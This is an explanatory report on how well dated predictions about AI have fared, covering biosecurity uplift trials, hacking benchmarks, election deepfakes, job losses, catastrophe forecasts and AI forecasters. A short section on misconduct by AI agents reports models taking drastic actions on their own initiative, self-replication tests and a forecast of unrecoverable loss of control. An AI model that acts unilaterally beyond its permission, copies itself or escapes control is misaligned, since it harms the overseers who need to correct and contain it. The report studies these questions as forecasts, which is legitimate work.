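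The later panel's forecasts of an epidemic are consistent with this. AI had already passed the virology test when its members answered, but their median for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' figure for a world where AI hadn't necessarily passed it. After they learned the trial's results, their median fell to 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and the definitions weren't identical, but people may not revise their forecasts as much as they say they would.

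### The case that the trial understates the danger

The most direct reply is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and RAND who read the participants' conversations with the models. They examined a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as having requested the right materials, but the researchers found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12/29), not 21% (12/56).

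Many of the failures thus happened before skill with equipment mattered, partly because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez and his co-authors say that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect, but it doesn't show how large, because the 29 people with workable plans may also have been the most capable participants.

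The reanalysis also casts doubt on the next set of forecasts. After seeing the 2025 results, the institute's forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They apparently took the result as a sign that laboratory skill was the main obstacle. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, these forecasts may be much too low.

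AI helps novices far more with on-screen tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study used eight sets of biology questions and problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. AI alone beats most virologists on that test, so a novice could score well by copying the AI's answers. The result shows that AI gives novices access to expert knowledge, but not that they could use it in a laboratory.

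Others doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and others, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, which involved scientists using Claude for research. The cases don't show that anybody built a weapon, or how much Claude helped.

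The objection was largely right about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it looks weaker for the models of 2026. Amodei's two-year date therefore seems too early if "all the missing pieces" includes guiding a beginner through the laboratory work. *AI and biological risk*, a forecaster's timeline, predicted that AI would be able to support novices in late 2025. That also seems too early, though it was on time by OpenAI's label. Settling Amodei's three-year date would require a similar trial with the models of July 2026. He correctly predicted the general direction when models could barely manage some of the steps.

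### Hacking

Amodei also listed cybersecurity among the fields where people might misuse AI "on a grand scale" within two to three years. The objection about laboratory skill is weaker here, because an AI agent can write attack code and run commands itself, without needing a person to carry out its advice.

AI Digest respondents underestimated the best score on Cybench, the test drawn from hacking contests, by 20 points. About half of that error may have come from an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Adding the 27 points of progress that respondents expected to the correct figure gives 72%, still 10 points below the actual 82%.

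Scores on other tests rose quickly too. Binksmith and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 solved 23% of the company's own professional-level contest problems, while Deep Research, released a few months later, solved 70%. By these measures, AI 2027 was about right to describe the leading model of late 2025 as a good hacker.

Contest problems are a better guide to hacking than exam questions are to virology, since the AI has to find and exploit a real weakness in a program. They can also be hard, with the fastest professional teams taking between 2 minutes and 25 hours to solve those in Cybench. But contest organisers guarantee that each problem has a solution, and nobody defends the system while the AI works. OpenAI's medium rating for Deep Research is likewise evidence of growing ability, but it doesn't measure how many real networks Deep Research could break into.

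### Misconduct by AI agents

Predictions that AI agents will deceive people or act without permission are harder to score, because an agent has to do these things without being told to, not just be able to do them. OpenAI's autonomy rating covers only ability, so the 65% forecast that it would rise was correct, but the rise isn't evidence of how OpenAI's models behave. Tests of self-replication have the same limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a perfect score on its test, RepliBench, wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in practice, or that it would try to.

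Anthropic said in 2025 that it was uncommon for Claude Opus 4 to take drastic actions on its own initiative, but that it did so more often than earlier models, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic implements advanced safety controls for powerful new AI model*. This fits the general warning that more capable agents would be harder to control. But few people had forecast how often such behaviour would occur, and the rate depends on the situations testers invent, so there is little to score.

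Ajeya Cotra made one of the few dated forecasts of an extreme outcome. In January 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was a 0.5% chance of an "unrecoverable loss of control" by the end of the year. She defined this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control and surviving even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to stop them. If the year ends without it, her Brier score will be 0.000025, and a forecaster who said 5% will score 0.0025. Both scores are close to 0, the perfect score, even though the second forecaster thought the disaster was ten times as likely.

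Her forecast about the automation of AI research, which she thought would most likely precede any loss of control this year, is easier to learn from. She gave a 10% chance that by 31 December the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Anthropic's September figure for how much of its research Claude leads is far below that level of automation.

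## Predictions of harm to people and society

Most dated claims that AI would cause harm concern elections, jobs or mass death. The election claims are the easiest to check because the votes have taken place.

### The 2024 elections

In 2024, 3.7 billion people in 72 countries were eligible to vote, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024). By then almost anyone could use AI to make a fairly convincing fake picture or voice recording. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and wrote that AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". Guriev (2024) recalls that many experts warned of a flood of political disinformation. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, told Michigan Public (2024) that his "nightmare situation" was a fake image, video or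 recording that would come out within a day of the vote and "set the world on fire". In a Pew survey that autumn, nearly eight times as many Americans expected people to use AI in the election mostly for bad purposes as expected mostly good ones.

None of these warnings came with a probability, and "could destabilize" is compatible with almost any outcome. The predicted flood is easier to check, and it didn't come. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in Wired's database of AI use in that year's elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to present the news to avoid government retaliation, and a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice.

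Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. People also used older tricks, such as slowing down a video to make a politician sound drunk, more often than AI. Fact-checkers found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI fakes in the US election, and over 20 times as many in Bangladesh.

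Other counts had similar results. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's European elections, and almost no evidence that they affected the results. Most of the deepfakes in a Purdue University database were satire, according to Poynter (2024). Researchers had warned in 2023 that AI would make foreign influence campaigns faster and cheaper, but the major campaigns in the US election relied on human actors.

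The best-known fake of the year was a robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A Democratic consultant commissioned it and said he wanted to raise alarm about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

The researchers counted fakes but didn't measure their effect on votes. Nobody knows how many people changed their minds or stayed at home because of something AI made. The databases also contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that theirs may have many gaps, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period. AI-written posts are probably harder to spot than fake videos, so any list of deepfakes will tend to miss them. It will also miss cases where a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated. Parsons (2024) reports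 in *What happened to the 'AI election'?* that some experts thought it was too early to know the full story.

Given these gaps, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The predicted flood of fakes probably didn't happen, though, because fakes that almost nobody notices could hardly cause widespread harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan deserve credit for predicting that there would be no misinformation apocalypse. They argued that making a lie was already easy, and that the hard part was getting it in front of people who might believe it. They graded their own prediction and decided which cases were deceptive, but the other counts support them.

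### Claims about jobs

In October 2014 Peter Sondergaard, research director at the technology research firm Gartner, predicted that one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines" by 2025 (Barajas 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). Nothing close to that happened. The US unemployment rate was 4.5% in November 2025. That figure alone doesn't refute him, because people who lose a job to a machine can find another, but people would almost certainly have noticed if machines had taken a third of all jobs in eleven years. Hinton's forecast about radiologists also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* grades as false a 2025 claim on X that an AI agent called Manus needed only six more months of improvement to replace half of all white-collar jobs.

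The most quoted job forecast is by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In May 2025 he told reporters that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This wording is a paraphrase from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). It gives no probability, and it isn't clear whether both outcomes have to happen for the forecast to be correct, or whether AI has to cause all the unemployment. A deep recession could also push the rate above 10%, as the pandemic did in 2020.

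Amodei has since varied his message, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI did 90% of a job, people might expand the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. By June he was warning again that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. He hasn't withdrawn the original dates, though the May remark could be read as a retraction.

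Peter McCrory, who heads economics at Anthropic, published a much calmer view in July 2026. He found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and wrote that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". Amodei and McCrory could both be right, since the period Amodei's prediction covers ends almost three years after McCrory's.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a shorter deadline in February 2026, saying that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Fortune (2026) summarized this as 18 months until people with law and business degrees were "out of luck", which is a claim about jobs rather than tasks. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI that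 year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Axios similarly reported this as a claim that mid-level programmers would soon be unnecessary, although he had said only that AI would eventually reduce the need for people to do the work.

| Claim | Made | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over a third of jobs (Gartner) | October 2014 | 2025 | Wrong |
| Half of entry-level office jobs go and unemployment reaches 10–20% (Amodei) | May 2025 | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Open |
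| AI can do most office tasks (Suleyman) | February 2026 | Between February and August 2027 | Open |
| AI causes no noticeable rise in unemployment (McCrory) | July 2026 | July 2027 | Open |

### What the labour figures show

Amodei's earliest date has passed without a rise in unemployment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, who do much of the work he was talking about, the rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

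At a 10% unemployment rate, the United States would have about 10 million more unemployed people than it has now. If the latest date Amodei's prediction allows is May 2030, unemployment would have to rise by roughly 240,000 people a month for three and a half years.

The unemployment rate can miss some job losses because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one fell from 62.5% to 61.8% over the year. If that share had stayed at 62.5% and all the extra people were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 5.1% instead of 4.0%. That is about half of Amodei's lower figure. People also leave the labour force for many reasons unrelated to AI, including retirement.

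The national rate is also a poor measure of entry-level jobs, which are a small part of the economy. The best-known evidence on those jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and compared employment in the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

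Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% by June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. The headline figure combines the two:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

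Many people misread the 19% gap as a 19% fall. One headline on AI Forecast Ledger's news page says entry-level employment is "down 19% in AI-impacted fields", but it is down 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they haven't shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their sample, which overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology companies and computer jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, a pattern that interest rates wouldn't obviously produce.

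SIEPR notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to have been the main cause, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in these jobs has weakened, but he finds no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers in general.

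AI is probably responsible for part of the gap. Amodei was right about which workers would be affected first, but even if AI caused the whole gap, 19% is well short of the half he described. The gap grew by four points in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that rate it would be about 36% by May 2030. For his claim to come true, the gap would have to grow much faster, which could happen if companies start using agents for whole jobs.

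### Dated claims of catastrophe

Public warnings that AI could kill huge numbers of people are common, but very few have a date that has already passed. Many of the best-known estimates of extinction risk cover the period to 2100, and others have no date. In October 2024, for instance, Elon Musk said there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Fortune, 2024). Nobody can score that prediction because he didn't say when it would happen or what "bad" meant.

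In 2014 Musk wrote in a comment on the website Edge that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or "10 years at most". His spokespeople confirmed the comment, since removed, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The fuller text in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* mentions bad superintelligences escaping into the internet, and no superintelligence existed by the end of 2024. His warning is best scored as a miss, although he could argue that he predicted only a risk.

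It would be unfair to count a more recent example, created mostly by headline writers, as a failed prediction of mass death. In June 2023 several news outlets, including The Irish Times in *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), reported that Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, had said AI could "kill many humans" within two years. No such killing had happened by June 2025. But Clifford had been describing what AI might be capable of, and according to Verdict he called two years the "bullish end of the spectrum" for AI overtaking human intelligence. IET, a British engineering body, reported that he said soon afterwards that the headlines didn't reflect his views.

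Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who bet against Gary Marcus, made a more specific claim, that AI capabilities able to cause "a very serious incident", with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this "likely false" for lack of strong evidence. That seems reasonable, though such capabilities could exist without having caused an incident.

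No prominent researcher seems to have said, in their own words, that AI would kill most of humanity by a date that has now passed. Critics who say that "doomers" keep wrongly predicting the end of the world are therefore mostly mistaken. But the lack of failed predictions doesn't show that the worried researchers are good forecasters, because predictions without dates can't be scored.

Forecasting websites have better-specified questions, though few of those about large-scale harm have come due.

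| Question | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025, an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, widely blamed on an AI cyberattack | 1% | No |
| By the end of 2025, an AI incident costing $1 billion or 100 lives | 15% | Date passed |
| By the end of 2026, the same | 34% | Due this month |
| Before 2032, an AI malfunction causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | 80% | Open |
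| Before 2032, an AI malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | 40% | Open |

The Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred wrote the first question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), and 84 people answered it. Their 1% forecast gets an almost perfect Brier score, but so would any other low forecast. The 2032 forecasts, also from Metaculus, are remarkably high. If forecasters there turn out to have been too worried, these questions are the most likely to show it.

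The second and third rows show July 2025 prices from Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, where people trade mostly with play money. The prices imply a 22% chance of an incident in 2026 if none happened in 2025 (19 points out of the remaining 85). If 2025 settles as No, the 15% forecast for that year will score 0.02.

This question may not be simple to settle, because people disagree about what AI has caused. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. One trader suggested that the outage might already count if ChatGPT had written the bug. The reply was that a person who reviews and submits code is responsible for it, whatever tool they used. The question's author plans to void any year that has only borderline cases. Such cases will become more common as AI writes more of the world's software, so the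 rule could leave a lot of real harm out of the record.

Nicholas Carlini's forecasting quiz has a question on how many deaths, or how much damage, an AI system will cause within three days by 2027. He counts only cases in which the AI was the primary cause, and suggests thinking about who would be legally or morally at fault. In a small prediction market that copies the question, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, traders put a 64% chance on the lowest range, under 100 deaths or $100 million. Yet the average of their forecast was 142,000 deaths, or $142 billion, because they gave 5% to the highest range, which has no upper limit. Quoting that average as their prediction would badly misrepresent what they expected.

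### Whether a failed alarm counts against the person who raised it

If a warning leads people to take precautions that prevent the harm, the forecast appears in the record as a miss.

The 2024 elections may be an example of this. California banned election deepfakes, and in the month before the US vote OpenAI blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). The R Street Institute attributes the quiet election partly to public awareness, good detection and Donald Trump's clear margin of victory.

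These precautions probably explain only a small part of the outcome, because a propagandist whom OpenAI turned away could have made a similar picture for a few hundred dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan think demand matters more, because people mostly accept lies that fit what they already believe, and there were already plenty of those. A third explanation, from PetaPixel, is that AI images weren't good enough yet. If that is right, the warnings were early and later elections will be worse. Kapoor and Narayanan expect better tools to make little difference, so elections with better tools will help show which explanation is right.

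Amodei says he wants to change the outcome, and told Axios that "the first step is warn". If unemployment is still low in 2030, he might say that the warning worked. Anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen could say the same, so he would need to name a policy that made the difference. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two probabilities, one with precautions and one without, as the biosecurity panel did for epidemics.

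Critics have a good argument that failed alarms should damage the credibility of the people who raise them. Otherwise, those people have little reason to be careful, and the public has no way to tell which alarms to take seriously. Kapoor and Narayanan list several failed alarms about misinformation alone. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model partly for fear that people would use it to produce misinformation. People raised similar fears before the 2020 US election and when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. None of the predicted waves of misinformation came. Musk wrote in 2014 that his warning was "not a case of crying wolf", but the critics would reply that people who raise false alarms may also believe them.

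A forecast of a 5% risk isn't wrong just because the disaster doesn't happen, but each year without one is some evidence that the risk was lower. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance every year and a relaxed one gives it 0.1%. One year without a disaster favours the relaxed forecaster by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05 to one. Ten such years favour the relaxed forecaster by about 1.7 to one, which is still weak evidence. If the worried forecaster had said 50% each year, the ratio after ten years would be about a thousand to one.

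How much a failed warning should count therefore depends on how confident the forecaster was. People who said a harm "could" happen should have given a probability at the time. They cannot fairly claim afterwards that they meant 5%, since they would have taken the credit if the harm had happened.

It also matters who raised the alarm and why. The World Economic Forum's mistake about elections is some reason to distrust other forecasts that assume a harm will spread as soon as AI makes it easy to cause, but it is no reason to distrust a virologist who is worried about epidemics.

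The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, agrees that "crazy things rarely happen" and that this is a reason to doubt predictions of imminent superintelligence (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). But he finds no conclusive argument against those predictions, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that the worried people might be right, and governments should take that into account. Amodei makes a similar point when he replies to his critics, "what if they're right?" That possibility is a good reason to prepare for a disaster, though it isn't evidence that one is coming.

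Nobody would be left to credit a correct prediction of extinction, as with Caplan's bets on the end of the world. Scrooge McDuck, a LessWrong user, argues that market prices on extinction questions therefore behave like opinion polls, and looks for a more testable approach in the sizes of other disasters. The sizes of plagues and wars, for example, follow a fairly regular curve, with the worst far deadlier than the middling ones. If AI disasters do the same, smaller ones should give some idea of how likely the largest are. This would fairly test people who expect the harm to grow gradually, but not Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects little upheaval before extinction.

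## Comparing the kinds of forecaster

Superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and volunteers have mostly answered different questions, so nobody can rank them just by comparing their scores. A few people have tried more direct comparisons, but the broadest comparison of AI forecasts is informal, and the largest formal study covers every subject, not just AI.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

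In October 2026 Todd reviewed what several kinds of forecaster had predicted over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected too little. Company leaders were almost the only group that had expected too much, and they were only slightly off. If you had assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months, he writes, "you'd have done pretty well".

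This amounts to multiplying the leaders' waiting times by between one and three, which fits some of the best-known cases. Dario Amodei allowed up to six months for AI to write 90% of code, and AI took 14 to 18 months to reach that share of Anthropic's merged code. OpenAI announced its research intern on time. But if Amodei meant all code, his claim fails even with the six months tripled, because AI's share was probably about half when the 18 months ended in September 2026. The rule is also of little use for longer forecasts. Amodei gave one to five years for unemployment of 10–20%, and tripling the longer figure would give him until 2040.

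Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters agrees with the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and the LEAP panel. That isn't independent support, since much of his evidence comes from LEAP. He graded his own forecasts too:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
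| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| US work assisted by AI, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

By his count, three of these five forecasts fell inside his intervals, and the two that missed, on mathematics and programming, were much too low. If he means the range between his 25% and 75% values, which the panel asks for, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. But the time horizon and revenue forecasts had not yet been settled when he wrote.

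Todd's worst forecast, with a Brier score of 0.86, was the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a famous open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Gary Marcus made much the same assumption when he dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast. More generally, Todd says he hedged between the old trend and the faster one, and gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration. He says his forecasts have been more accurate since he corrected this at the end of 2025.

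Todd has a stake in the result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. A finding that almost everyone underestimated AI vindicates the article. His own errors also vindicate it, so they are easier for him to admit.

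The period Todd chose matters even more. Suppose a company leader expects a benchmark score to rise by 40 points every year, and a superforecaster always expects 10. The leader will look more accurate in a year when it rises by 35, and the superforecaster will in a year when it rises by 12, even if neither knew anything about that particular year. Progress was exceptionally fast in the 18 months Todd scored. Company leaders would probably have ranked last if someone had scored predictions about self-driving cars in the late 2010s.

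### A million forecasts on every subject

The same month, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and three colleagues. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), they analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and 12 subjects. The forecasts were very well calibrated on average, and were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through the time a question was open. After that, they became more accurate mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen.

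The abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) reports the same broad pattern on all four platforms, even though Polymarket and Kalshi users bet real money and Metaculus users stake none. Perhaps money matters less than advocates of betting tend to think. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) found some support for this on Polymarket. Traders who win a bet often spend the winnings on the other markets they follow, so Decker could study the effect of extra money that arrives by luck. It made no difference to accuracy in the short run, though he adds that the prospect of a bigger market might still encourage people to prepare better forecasts.

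Decker also points out that well-calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily informative. But the markets' forecasts were informative, because their Brier scores were consistently better than those of the other forecasts he compared them with, except in sport, where bookmakers' odds were about as good.

The study's results by subject seem to contradict Todd's claim that people underestimated AI, because the platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events involving technology. Their probabilities were also too high for military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections.

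AI questions may differ from the rest of the technology category. Suppose the platforms gave a 40% chance to each of 900 ordinary technology events and 100 AI events, and that 35% of the ordinary events and 55% of the AI events happened. Then 37% of all the events would have happened, so the technology forecasts would look slightly too high overall even though the AI forecasts were much too low. The study doesn't separate AI questions from the others, so it can't show whether this happened.

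The type of question may matter too. Many technology questions are about whether a company will release something by a certain date, and companies are often late. Metaculus volunteers overestimated AI on yes-or-no questions of that general kind before 2021, but in a later tournament they underestimated benchmark scores. A forecaster can easily expect a product too early and still underestimate how good it will be.

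The results also don't justify much confidence about distant events. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future might be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract says only that the forecasts contain meaningful information. The study's longest questions ran for years, not the decades that extinction forecasts cover.

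### Near-term accuracy and long-run danger

The XPT collected both kinds of forecast. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. One way to judge which group to believe is to check whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried.

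The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divides participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compares the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI early were no more accurate about benchmarks than people who expected it late.

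The test was too weak to show much about whether good forecasters have special insight into catastrophe. Most participants had similar scores, so luck must have strongly affected their ranking. If skill explained only 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and estimated risk would appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3). With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the institute would probably have missed it.

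The 38 questions also covered subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and it isn't clear why someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen should be good at predicting whether AI will kill everyone. On the three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, the experts, who were the more worried group, gave higher probabilities to what happened. This is a small point in their favour, but the four results were correlated, and people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to become experts on it.

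Even a perfect record on AI progress would leave much of the disagreement untouched. An estimate of extinction risk depends on two probabilities:

P(extinction from AI) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(extinction if it arrives)

Questions about benchmarks mostly test estimates of whether advanced AI will arrive. Suppose a superforecaster gives advanced AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 and extinction a 0.63% chance if it does, for an overall risk of 0.38%. If recent progress convinces her that advanced AI is certain to arrive by then, her overall estimate rises to 0.63%, about a fifth of the experts' 3%. Faster progress might also make extinction more likely if advanced AI arrives, by leaving less time for safety research, but she can't tell from a benchmark score how much more likely.

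Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show which group forecast better, either. If humanity survives, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction as under the experts' 3% (0.9962/0.97).

A better test would check whether the people who did well on short-range forecasts decades ago also did well on long-range ones, but old long-range forecasts are often too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, where it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. The next batch of XPT questions settles in 2030 and includes spending on computer research, the share of people in the labour force and the number of serious public health emergencies. The institute plans to check whether people who do well over those eight years have different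 views about extinction. That will be more informative than the results so far, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

### AI systems as forecasters

During 2026 AI systems caught up with skilled human forecasters on general questions, or came very close. The fairest evidence is from Metaculus' contests between ten professionals and the ten best AI systems. Wilson gives the AI team's deficit in points per question for six of them:

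| Contest | AI team's deficit |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The result also depends on choosing good systems, since a team of all 274 systems that entered in the summer trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to anyone. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of the AI systems in it, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026.

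The evidence from ForecastBench is weaker. An AI system ranked above the superforecasters there for the first time, on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* suggests that such systems may be copying market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. A copied forecast may be accurate, but it adds no information to the market price. *The copier line* compares 527 entries with the market prices and finds that none did reliably better and 442 did significantly worse, so most would have scored higher by repeating the price.

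Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, in which the AI system matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s percent. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score on that question was less than 0.01 better than the market's.

AI systems have not been good at forecasting AI, whatever their skill on general questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls the field "a forecasting anomaly" because both top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, which gives the 5% forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

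Part of this may be due to copying, since a system that relies heavily on human forecasts will repeat their errors, which on AI have mostly been in one direction. A model's training data also ends months before anyone uses it, so its information about what AI can do may be outdated unless it searches carefully. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is an anomaly. They could be right, because AI results are so closely correlated that one unexpected burst of progress can make dozens of forecasts from different years wrong.

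Superforecasters and, more recently, AI systems have shown that skill at forecasting politics and economics doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI. An AI system's success on elections and interest rates therefore isn't a good reason to trust its estimate of when AGI will arrive, or how dangerous it will be, over a good human forecaster's.

Governments also want to know how much a particular law would reduce the danger, which is harder to forecast because it requires comparing the world with the law to the world without it. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test forecasts of cause and effect. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see what difference it made.
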